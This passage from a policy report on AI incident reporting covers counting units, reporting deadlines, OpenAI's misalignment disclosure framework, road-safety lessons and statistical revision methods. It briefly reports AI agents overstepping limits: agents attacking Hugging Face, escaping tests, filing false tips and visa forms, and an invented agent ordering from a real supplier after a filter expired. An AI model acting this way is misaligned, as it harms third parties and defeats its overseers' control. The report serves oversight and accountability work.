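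The first column is the least useful because it counts posts and break-ins together and depends on how many copies of an agent the developer ran. Affected parties matter more, but a developer often learns late who they are, and a near miss may have none. The failure is the best main unit because it is what the developer has to fix. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) comes close to this approach, covering losses to users around the world in a single entry in its monitor.

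Counting failures also has drawbacks, because a firm can describe several faults as one, and a failure that harms 10,000 people counts no more than one that harms nobody. The form should therefore ask for all three numbers, and the receiving body, not the developer, should decide which events belong together. A reasonable rule is that two events are one incident if the same behaviour occurred both times because the same safeguard was missing or broken, and both events happened before the developer fixed that safeguard. If the behaviour returns after the developer has announced a fix, it is a new incident.

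Nobody can apply this rule reliably on the first day, when the cause is still uncertain. The receiving body should give each notice its own ID and link the notices later if they turn out to concern the same failure. It would have needed to do this in July, when Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attacker four days later.

### Stages, deadlines and clocks

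Existing schemes differ on how soon the first report is due and what should follow it. Most cover only serious events, and some are binding, so a voluntary scheme can use their timetables without adopting their scope.

| Scheme | Status | First report | What starts the clock | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, though signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Update at least every 4 weeks until resolved, final report within 60 days of resolution |
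| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Law | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The provider becomes aware of the incident | A complete report follows if the first was incomplete |
| California's SB 53 | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | The developer may file an amended report |
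| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with effect from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Unconfirmed |
| Representative Moran's bill | Proposal | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| SAFE | Proposal for a voluntary scheme | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Analysis, notice to affected parties, recommendations |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary, one company | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed limit for complex cases | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

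The two European schemes use different reporting channels. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office under the Code, while Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

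The details of Moran's bill are the least certain. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. KTBB's *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill* (2026), published in Texas the next morning, is probably about the same bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a separate bill on shutting systems down, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July.

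SAFE's announcement focused on what would happen after a report arrived. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance would analyse incidents, tell the parties affected and point out safeguards that keep failing across its members.

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose an alert sounds on 1 June, staff realise on 3 June that an agent has escaped its test, and lawyers conclude on 20 June that the escape meets the legal definition. If "discovery" means 3 June, California's 15-day limit makes the report due on 18 June. New York allows only three days, but its report isn't due until 23 June if "determination" means 20 June. An earlier version of the New York law would have started the period once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an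 incident had occurred. That test is better because slow legal analysis doesn't extend the deadline.

A voluntary scheme for AI developers could use this timetable:

1. **First notice:** within 72 hours of the time when staff have good reason to believe that an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit, or within 24 hours if people are still in danger.
2. **Update:** every four weeks until the final report, even if nothing has changed. Otherwise the receiving body can't tell a continuing investigation from an abandoned one.
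3. **Final report:** within 60 days of containing the incident, with any question that remains open marked "unknown".
4. **Closure:** when the receiving body has checked the answers and someone independent has checked the fix. New information reopens the record.

The intervals for updates and final reports follow the EU Code. The 72-hour limit is demanding but realistic. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face and Anthropic's first notice about its April breaches came within three days of detection, but the notices to Philadelphia's police, the State Department and Australia would have missed the limit. Those notices went to the affected parties, whom a developer should tell directly instead of waiting for the receiving body to do so.

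Since none of these clocks runs before detection, the form should also ask when the developer last searched the relevant logs.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its own timetable on 16 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes how it works. Any employee can flag behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and put the case on one of three tracks:

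- Cases **ready for disclosure** need little further work, and OpenAI aims to publish them within six business days.
- Cases that need a **minor investigation** have a target of 12 business days.
- Cases that need a **larger investigation**, which OpenAI also calls the "slow track", may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review. They have no fixed timetable.

Without public holidays, six business days are eight to ten calendar days, and 12 are 16 to 18. Both targets are fairly ambitious because they are for publication, whereas the legal deadlines in the table above are for reports to authorities. OpenAI is also willing to publish before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report.

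The targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice, as the first six reports show. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, and OpenAI published those cases 114, 69 and 38 days later.

The dates also show why a form needs to record occurrence and discovery separately. OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, yet The Standard reports that the earliest was from October 2025. Both can be true if OpenAI counted from the date of discovery. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October test in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it. This is probably the case that Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May, which would mean it went unnoticed for about seven months.

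The slow track is the framework's main weakness. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on that track, so the cases most likely to involve victims have no deadline. A complicated investigation is a good reason to delay the final report, but not the first notice. The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, separates the two. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, however long the full explanation takes, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

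OpenAI also decides which flagged cases to publish. It warned that the six reports describe individual instances, don't show how often misalignment occurs across its models, and don't reflect the full range or severity of the cases the framework covers. Readers therefore can't use them to compare OpenAI with another developer or to judge whether its models are improving. OpenAI could help a little by publishing how many cases its employees flag, how many go on each track and how long the slow ones have been open.

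The framework may still matter beyond OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki events. Voluntary criteria may therefore be the only ones that apply to such cases for now.

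### What crash reports have taught the US road-safety regulator

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, under its Standing General Order. The original rules set two stages for serious crashes: a report within one day of the company learning about the crash, and an update by the tenth day. In 2025 NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days. The order is compulsory, unlike the AI channels, but a voluntary scheme would face the same practical problems.

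NHTSA gives each report an ID and a version number, and its data files can contain several versions of a report that has been updated. Anyone who counts rows without selecting the latest version of each report will count some crashes more than once.

Duplicates can also come from different companies, since a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may both have to report a crash. NHTSA links such reports with a shared incident identifier. One AI incident could easily produce three reports, from the developer, an outside testing firm and the victim, so a receiving body should check new notices against open ones. It should also accept "unknown" as the developer's name, because the victim may not know whose agent was responsible.

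Redactions have limited what outsiders can learn. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely done so. Other engineers would learn the most from these fields, and an AI developer would probably want to withhold their equivalents. NHTSA's files at least label redacted text, so readers don't mistake it for missing information.

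Access to data affects how many crashes a company reports and how soon. NHTSA warns that manufacturers whose cars send back data automatically may learn of crashes that others never hear about. But these manufacturers can still report late. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes several months after they happened. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

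The most serious reporting failure involved the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first report and its ten-day update both left out the dragging, although staff had seen video of it. The update didn't correct the first report because the company already knew about the omission. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

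### A rule for honest early errors

A developer that expects trouble for every mistake will delay its first notice until it is sure of everything. The receiving body could prevent this with a rule such as the following:

> A developer faces no penalty and loses no protection for an error in its first notice if it believed what it wrote, marked what was uncertain and asked the staff who handled the event. It must correct the report within seven days of learning of a significant error.

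"Penalty" should cover more than fines. A receiving body that publicly criticised every corrected report, or lowered a firm's rating for each correction, would also discourage early filing.

Existing laws contain parts of this rule. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time from its ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But California permits amended reports without requiring them. The rule needs a duty to correct, because otherwise a firm could file a reassuring first notice, learn that the notice was wrong and leave it in place. The proposed rule would not have protected Cruise, because its staff knew about the dragging when the company filed its report.

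The hardest question is whose knowledge counts. The people who wrote OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier warnings it left out, but on-call staff did. Counting only the writers' knowledge would let a company protect itself by telling them very little, while counting every employee's would make it hard for a large firm to file anything safely within 72 hours. A workable compromise is to require the writers to ask the teams that handled the event, and the form can include a field for listing the teams they consulted.

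The rule could also encourage vague first notices that commit the firm to nothing. The three codes make these easier to spot, because nearly every field will be marked "unknown". It is harder to judge a firm by the direction of its corrections, because honest firms will often have to raise their early figures as investigators tend to find more victims. OpenAI's list of affected services grew in this way after its first statement. A receiving body that suspects bad faith should find out when someone at the firm first knew the correct answer, and compare that date with the date of the correction.

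### One incident in four versions

In an invented case, a developer tests whether an agent can order laboratory supplies from a practice website. When the practice site fails to load, the agent finds a real supplier and orders from it. The developer's staff recognise the problem on 2 March, warn the supplier the next day and send a first notice on 4 March.

| Field | First notice, 4 March | Update, 1 April | Final report, 28 April | Closure, 20 May |
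|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 March (estimated) | 11 February (known) | 11 February (known) | 11 February (known) |
| First warning sign | Unknown | 15 February (known) | 15 February (known) | 15 February (known) |
| Recognised as an incident | 2 March (known) | 2 March (known) | 2 March (known) | 2 March (known) |
| Agent runs | 3 (estimated) | 14 (estimated) | 13 (known) | 13 (known) |
| Outside parties | 1 (estimated) | 3 (estimated) | 2 (known) | 2 (known) |
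| Value of goods shipped | Unknown | $2,300 (estimated) | $2,150 (known) | $2,150 (known) |
| Cause | Practice site failed to load (suspected) | Filter blocking outside websites had expired (suspected) | Expired filter (confirmed) | Expired filter (confirmed) |
| Password used | Not applicable, as the shop needs no login | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Model | Withheld from the public, as it is unreleased | Withheld from the public | Withheld from the public | Named, after its release |
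| Linked reports | None known | None known | None known | Supplier's notice of 16 February |

According to the first notice, the developer reported the incident three days after it started, which looks quick. By 26 March a log search has found earlier orders and a message from a contractor who noticed a strange order confirmation on 15 February. The developer files its update six days later, within the seven days the rule allows. The reporting delay is now 21 days, and 19 of them passed before the developer recognised the incident.

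The final report lowers three of the numbers. The number of runs falls from 14 to 13 and the value of the goods falls by $150, because one run was actually a $150 order that a member of staff placed by hand to test the shop. The number of suppliers falls from three to two, because two of them are trading names of the same company. The record also shows that the first suspected cause was incomplete, because the failed practice site explains why the agent looked elsewhere but not how it reached the internet.

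Before closing the case, the receiving body matches it to a notice that one supplier filed in February about orders from an unknown automated customer. The body now counts one incident instead of two and needs to revise any total it has already published for February or March.

Under the good-faith rule, the developer keeps its protection for the wrong start date, the wrong counts and the incomplete cause. Its answer of "unknown" for the first warning sign was honest if the person who wrote the notice had asked the testing team and nobody mentioned the contractor's message. But if the writer had already read the message, the answer was false, and the correction on 1 April would not restore the protection.

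## Correct earlier reports and publish the revisions

When a developer corrects a report, or the receiving body finds that two notices describe the same incident, any total that included them may be out of date. The receiving body has to decide when to change the total, how to explain the change and whether to keep the old figure available. US statistical agencies have been revising published figures for decades, and they publish the usual size of their revisions.

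### How US agencies revise GDP and payrolls

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates GDP, the value of what the country produces, three times for each quarter. According to BEA (2026), it publishes the "advance" estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends and two more at about 60 and 90 days, as fuller data arrive. BEA updates the figures again every autumn and overhauls them about every five years. Some data, such as tax records, can take years to arrive, and a first estimate delayed until then would be of little use.

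Between 2000 and 2024, the estimate of quarterly real GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points from the advance to the third estimate. The average change from the advance to the latest estimate is larger. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) puts it at 1.2 points in its text and 1.3 in its table. But 95% of the time, the early estimates correctly showed whether GDP was rising or falling. They are therefore good enough to tell whether the economy is growing, but not whether it is growing at 2% or 3%.

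The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate of monthly job growth about three weeks after the period it covers. Many answers arrive too late to be included. According to BLS slides, the average collection rate in 2020–2023 was 68.3% at the first estimate, 89.0% at the second and 92.8% at the third.

BLS then leaves the figure alone until its annual adjustment to tax records. BLS lowered the job total for March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, according to its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), compared with an average adjustment of 0.2% in either direction over the previous ten years. In August 2026, BLS gave a preliminary estimate that the next adjustment would remove 79,000 jobs. BLS will not change the official series until February 2027, according to a Brazilian news report, *Nos EUA, revisão preliminar do payroll aponta ajuste de -79 mil vagas* (2026). Readers therefore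 learn early that a correction is coming, and the series changes only once.

BLS's *CES Vintage Data Information* describes the bureau's vintage archive, which contains every value published since May 2003 and a separate sheet explaining any large, non-standard revisions.

On 4 December 2026, BLS cut its estimates of job growth in September and October by a combined 78,000, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported. The estimate for September fell from 60,000 to 3,000. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* explains that the earlier estimates had been too high, not that 78,000 people had just lost their jobs. If an incident register added 14 late reports to an old quarter, readers could similarly mistake them for 14 new incidents.

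### What average revisions reveal

A revision is the later figure minus the earlier one. The mean revision is the average of these differences with their plus and minus signs, and the mean absolute revision is the average without the signs:

Mean revision = sum of (later − first) ÷ number of periods

Mean absolute revision = sum of |later − first| ÷ number of periods

BLS's *Technical information* explains that the mean revision shows whether revisions tend to go in one direction, while the mean absolute revision shows how large they are. If revisions raise one month's figure by 40,000 and lower the next month's by 40,000, the mean revision is zero and the mean absolute revision is 40,000.

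The table uses the 2023 BEA page and the BLS payroll revision table. The 2025 averages cover the ten months that have both a first and a third estimate.

| Figure | Estimates compared | Period | Mean revision | Mean absolute revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth (annual rate) | Advance and third | 1996–2022 | +0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Real GDP growth (annual rate) | Advance and latest | 1996–2022 | +0.1 points | 1.3 points |
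| Monthly change in payrolls | First and third | Since 2003 | +8,000 | 51,000 |
| Monthly change in payrolls | First and third | 2025 | −57,000 | 57,000 |

Since 2003, upward and downward payroll revisions have nearly cancelled out, although the typical revision was large. But all ten revisions in 2025 were downward, and those in 2021 raised the figures by an average of 159,000 jobs. Revisions can therefore lean one way for a year even if they balance out over two decades, so four quarters of revisions are too few to show that an incident register is biased.

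Past revisions can also show how uncertain a new figure is. BEA (2021) gives the standard deviation of the revision from the advance to the second GDP estimate as 0.63 percentage points. If revisions follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the advance estimate is 2% growth, the second estimate a month later has about a 95% chance of falling between 0.8% and 3.2%. The operators of a new register have no past revisions to use and should tell readers so.

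Small revisions do not prove that a figure is accurate. BEA's *Revisions to GDP, GDI, and Their Major Components* points out that nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so nobody can measure how far an estimate is from it. Similarly, an incident count may stay the same only because nobody is sending corrections.

### News or noise

In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) tested whether anyone could have predicted revisions to estimates of US output from information available when BEA made its earlier estimates. If BEA makes the best use of the information it has, a revision reflects only "news" that arrived later and is unpredictable. If the first estimate is instead the later figure plus a random measurement error, the revision removes "noise". An unusually high first estimate is then probably too high, so one can predict a downward revision.

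The two possibilities leave different patterns in the data:

| | News | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the revision correlated with the first estimate? | No | Yes |
| Is the revision correlated with the revised figure? | Yes | No |
| How does the spread of growth rates change with each revision? | It widens | It narrows |

When revisions add new information, the revised figures are more spread out than the first ones, because a good forecaster with little information stays close to the average. Correcting random errors narrows the spread, because those errors had scattered the first figures.

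Mankiw and Shapiro examined 28 quarters, from 1976 to 1982, and found that revisions mostly reflected new information. The standard deviation of growth, before adjusting for inflation, rose from 4.0 points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the final ones. Earlier estimates, interest rates and share prices did not predict the revisions. One exception was that estimates rose slightly, on average, between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, though they thought this might be a statistical accident.

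The revisions were still large. When the first estimate showed no growth after inflation, the final figure had only an 80% chance of falling between −2.8% and +2.8%.

Early figures for the US money supply looked more like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that this may be because BEA's staff use judgement to adjust their estimates, whereas the Federal Reserve both controls and measures the money supply, and so may be reluctant to do the same. A developer reporting on its own models is in a similar position. Its lawyers may prefer a count of confirmed victims to an engineer's estimate of the likely total.

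Suppose a developer's first notices about three incidents list 2, 4 and 10 affected organisations, and its final reports list 3, 6 and 15. Each count has risen by half. If this pattern continues, readers can multiply the count in the developer's next first notice by 1.5 to get a better estimate. The developer could have done the same before filing, so its first notices did not contain its best estimates. It may have listed only confirmed organisations, so the pattern does not prove bad faith. The form should ask for both a confirmed count and a best estimate. The confirmed count will usually rise, but revisions to the best estimate should be unpredictable.

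A few cases cannot settle the matter, though. NDTV Profit's *US Job Growth Marked Down 79,000 In Preliminary Estimate* reports that preliminary annual adjustments have lowered the payroll figures in seven of the past eight years. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven of the eight would go the same way about 7% of the time. Despite the run of reductions, the median forecast of economists surveyed before the 2026 adjustment was a rise of 183,000. Mankiw and Shapiro warned that their sample of 28 observations was small, and a developer with four incidents a year would need seven years to match it. A receiving body should therefore start by testing all developers' notices together.

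### Rules for an incident register

The agencies' methods suggest six rules for a register of incidents:

1. Each record gets a permanent identifier, which the register never reuses.
2. Every change creates a new dated version, and readers can still open the old ones.
3. Each new version carries a code giving the reason for the change.
4. When the register merges two records, the retired identifier points to the surviving one. When it splits a record, the original points to all the new ones.
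5. A withdrawn record leaves the count but stays visible, with the date and the reason.
6. The register changes its definitions only on dates it has announced, and reports the effect separately.

The CVE Program, which assigns identifiers to software vulnerabilities, already follows much of this practice. If it rejects a record, the identifier stays in the public list, marked as rejected, often with a note pointing to the record it duplicated.

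Reason codes let readers see what lies behind a total. The BLS slides divide one upward revision of 56,000 jobs into 28,000 from late responses and 28,000 from seasonal adjustment. An incident register could use these codes:

| Reason code | Effect on the count | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | Adds one | Anthropic's January breach, disclosed in September |
| New information | Usually none | OpenAI's discovery that its models had also used accounts on four other services |
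| Error | Usually none | Hugging Face's correction to the length of the attack |
| Merge | Removes one | Hugging Face's notice about an unknown attacker and OpenAI's statement five days later |
| Split | Adds one or more | Anthropic's four breaches, if one turned out to have a different cause |
| Withdrawal | Removes one | The German wiki, if the register accepted OpenAI's view that it was not a security incident |
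| Changed definition | Could go either way | A decision to start counting near misses |

The receiving body should choose the code and decide on withdrawals. Otherwise a developer could describe a careless mistake as new information, or remove an embarrassing case by reclassifying it. The body may sometimes have to hide details, for example to protect someone's personal data, but it can leave the identifier, dates and reason in place.

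Changes in definition should be handled separately from other revisions. Mankiw and Shapiro give the example of BEA deciding to count housework in national output. They excluded such changes from their test by using a series that BEA had kept on one set of definitions. BEA normally introduces new definitions in its annual or five-yearly updates. If an incident register with 41 incidents in a quarter began counting near misses and found 25 of them, it should publish both 41 and 66 for that quarter. It should also recalculate earlier quarters where the old records are detailed enough, and mark a break in the series where they are not.

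### One quarter in three vintages

In this invented example, a register publishes its count for January to March 2027 at the end of April and revises it in July and October.

| | 30 April | 30 July | 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous count | — | 30 | 38 |
| Late reports | — | +9 | +5 |
| Duplicates removed | — | −1 | −1 |
| Withdrawn | — | 0 | −1 |
| **Published count** | **30** | **38** | **41** |

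By October the register has added 14 incidents, merged 2 duplicates into existing entries and withdrawn 1 incident, raising the count from 30 to 41. In July it merged a hospital's notice about an unknown intruder with the developer's report. In October it merged a developer's report with one from its testing firm, and withdrew a case in which the agent turned out to have followed its operator's instructions.

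The net revision of +11 combines 14 additions and three removals. All three removals came from the original 30 records, so the April count included only 27, or about two thirds, of the 41 incidents in the October count. Estimates of how many reports are still to come start from past revisions like this one.

Suppose the register then publishes a first count of 33 for April to June. The first count for the previous quarter was 30, so the first count has risen by 3. It appears to have fallen only if readers compare it with the previous quarter's latest count of 38. The register should print the two first counts side by side, because most readers will not look them up in the archive.

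### Corrections that cannot wait

A fixed calendar suits totals, duplicates, cause codes and most late reports. It also makes it harder for anyone to hold back an awkward revision until a quieter week. A correction has to go out at once, however, if someone could use it to avoid harm, for example when:

- an agent that the developer said it had stopped is still running
- investigators find another victim who has not heard about the incident
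- a stolen password that the first notice described as cancelled still works
- the developer's fix has failed, or its advice to users was wrong

The receiving body should tell the people at risk about a correction before publishing it. A correction saying that a stolen password still works would help attackers if it appeared before the owner could change the password. The receiving body should contact the owner, mark the current version "do not rely on this", and publish the details once the password no longer works. It can update the quarterly total on the normal date.

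A similar rule applies to US company accounts. A listed company that concludes investors should no longer rely on its past financial statements because of an error must generally say so within four business days, even if the corrected statements will take months.

Some corrections are urgent because they clear an innocent party, as Hugging Face's correction about the maintainers of the ExploitGym test did, even though nobody's safety depended on it. Suspicion can damage a small organisation quickly, so such corrections should not wait for a quarterly release.

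Everything else should be released to everyone at the same time. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general called for more safeguards after BLS released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024. Early access to such figures is valuable to traders, and early access to incident counts could become valuable too once AI developers' shares are publicly traded.

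### How people react to revisions

On 1 August 2025, BLS cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and called the figures "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that Trump offered no evidence, and no evidence of manipulation has emerged. BLS had first estimated that the economy gained 147,000 jobs in June. It cut that gain to 14,000 in the August report and revised it to a loss of 13,000 in its next estimate.

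Publishing revisions openly did not protect McEntarfer from dismissal. USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* calls the payroll survey a "gold standard of data revision transparency", and its two monthly revisions followed a published routine. Trump's first choice to replace her, a critic of the bureau, lost the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, by 51 votes to 47. Hours earlier, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

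The head of an incident register may hesitate to publish a large correction, or look for reasons to delay it. If the register is inside the US government, pressure could come from a president who has promised not to stifle AI; if developers fund it, pressure could come from them. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that BLS would announce it in advance, with the supporting research. A register could adopt the same rule and give its head a fixed term with narrow grounds for dismissal. McEntarfer's case suggests that this protection has to be legally enforceable, because custom alone did not stop the president from dismissing her.

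Revisions also attract criticism because people have already acted on the old figure. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on 16 September 2026, and BLS later lowered its estimate of July and August job growth by 60,000, according to Protos' *US jobs data revised lower after Fed rate hike*. The article repeats a blogger's unverifiable claim that the Fed would not have raised rates if it had known about the revision. A government that tightened or relaxed its AI rules based on the first count for a single quarter could face the same criticism, and would do better to wait for a revision unless the danger was immediate.

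Correcting a report can expose a company to legal risk. In a US securities lawsuit, shareholders usually have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, and a correction gives them a date for that disclosure. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, but courts have often declined to extend that protection to reports on what went wrong. A developer may therefore take on more legal risk by explaining a fault than by fixing it. Leaving a false statement in place is also risky, as the Cruise case shows. A safe harbour for prompt corrections would make it easier for developers to decide whether to correct a report.

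### Whether easy correction invites careless notices

If corrections carry no penalty, a developer could report two affected organisations while journalists are paying attention and then, six weeks later, raise the number to nine. It might also underreport through carelessness, because checking takes time and errors go unpunished. The usual reply is that a public revision history will expose firms that repeatedly underreport.

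The two revision measures can help separate these cases. A firm that deliberately understates its incidents will have a mean revision well above zero. Careless mistakes are more likely to go in both directions, which leaves the mean close to zero but the mean absolute revision large. An honest firm that files very early can look careless by this measure, but most of its changes will be coded as new information rather than errors.

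With so few developers, chance can also produce suspicious patterns. If honest best estimates are equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of five upward revisions in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Among six honest developers with five incidents each, the chance that at least one has such a record is about 17%. A run like this is a good reason to ask who at the firm knew what and when, but it doesn't justify removing the firm's protection.

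Exposure also depends on people seeing the correction, and a withdrawn explanation can keep circulating, as Anthropic's did. A register should send each significant correction to everyone who received the first notice, and old links should open the latest version.

Publishing each firm's revision record could also encourage late reporting, since a firm can avoid revisions by waiting to file. The register should therefore show each firm's reporting delay beside its revisions. A developer that files within three days and later adds four victims to its report has done more for those at risk than one that files a flawless report after two months.

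A developer that never corrects its reports will have a revision history that shows no errors. The history can reveal a false first notice only if the developer or someone else later supplies the truth, so the receiving body also needs to check a sample of final reports against victims' records and auditors' findings.

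## Estimate what has not been reported

Correcting reports improves only the records that a register already holds. Other incidents may be missing because the report is late, because whoever knew about the incident decided not to report it, or because nobody noticed it. Each of these causes needs a different estimation method.

| Missing incidents | Example from 2026 | Method | What it requires |
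|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late | Anthropic's January breach, disclosed in September | Reporting triangle | A record of past delays |
| Never reported | The German wiki, had Reuters not revealed it | Capture-recapture | Two sources that could each have listed the incident |
| Never detected | The false tip to Philadelphia's police, had Anthropic not searched its logs | Audit of randomly sampled logs | Surviving logs and an auditor who can read them |

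While an incident is missing, nobody can tell which row it belongs in. In August, the Philadelphia tip could still have turned out to be late, unreported or undetected. Estimates from the three methods can overlap, so a register should not simply add them up.

### Late reports

Insurers must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet. They estimate these claims with a reporting triangle, a table with a row for each period in which accidents occurred and a column for each successive count. In this invented example, a register of AI incidents counts each quarter's incidents at quarter-end and again three and six months later. The figures in italics are estimates.

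| Quarter in which incidents occurred | First count | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| April to June | 25 | 40 | *45* |
| July to September | 30 | *48* | *54* |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The first two quarters have both a first count and a three-month count. Together they grew from 45 to 72, a factor of 1.6.
2. Only the January quarter has a six-month count. It grew from 32 to 36, a factor of 1.125.
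3. The April quarter should therefore reach 45 (40 × 1.125), and the July quarter 54 (30 × 1.6 × 1.125).

The estimated total is 135 incidents. The register holds 106 of them, so it is about 79% complete. The estimated totals rise throughout, from 36 to 45 to 54, whereas incidents appear to fall in the summer in the latest counts of 36, 40 and 30.

The factor of 1.125 comes from a single quarter. If four more reports had arrived for January to March, the factor would have been 1.25 and the estimated total would have been 150 instead of 135. The method also treats the six-month count as final, but Anthropic reported most of the visa forms more than a year after its model filed them. The operators of a new register should describe 135 as the number of incidents they expect to hear about within six months of each quarter's end, and add columns for longer delays as the register gets older.

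Delays also vary by type of incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied delay corrections of this kind to the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The average delay was 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A few very late reports can greatly raise an average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a register should use a separate triangle for each type once it has enough cases.

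Public health agencies use the same reasoning for provisional death counts. In the United States, medical examiners may need months to finish toxicology tests after a suspected drug overdose, so many recent death records list the cause as pending. The National Center for Health Statistics publishes both the number of overdose deaths reported so far and a higher "predicted" number. It bases the prediction on the share of records still pending and on how far earlier provisional counts fell short of the final ones. An incident register could likewise publish 30 and 54 side by side and use the number of open investigations to improve its estimate.

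Deaths are easier to estimate, however, because nearly every death eventually produces a certificate. Many AI incidents may never be reported, and the triangle estimates only the reports that will arrive.

It also assumes that developers will report as slowly as they did before. Suppose the July quarter had 54 incidents, but a new 72-hour deadline led developers to report 45 of them by the first count instead of 30. The triangle would still multiply the first count by 1.8 and estimate 81, so faster reporting would look like a rise in incidents.

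A one-off log search can cause a similar error. If one developer searched its January logs and reported ten more incidents, the six-month count for that quarter would be 46 and the growth factor about 1.44. Applying this factor to the later quarters would raise the estimated total from 135 to about 173, but that assumes similar batches will be found in those quarters too. The register's staff should leave such a batch out of the factor unless they expect developers to repeat the search.

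The rate of reports to a public database can also change with who submits them and how much media interest there is. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024, so the number of new reports would fall if one of them took a long break. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that public attention brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

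The recognition dates on the report forms can reveal some of these changes. If the gap between recognition and filing has shortened, the register should give older quarters less weight.

### Unreported incidents and capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a third of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. A receiving body can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of incidents by treating the developers' reports as one catch and the incidents found by victims, journalists and outside researchers as another.

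Suppose developers list 40 incidents and outsiders list 30, with 20 on both lists. Developers reported two thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 60:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 10 are on neither. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70 for the total, so the data are consistent with anything from no missing incidents to about 20.

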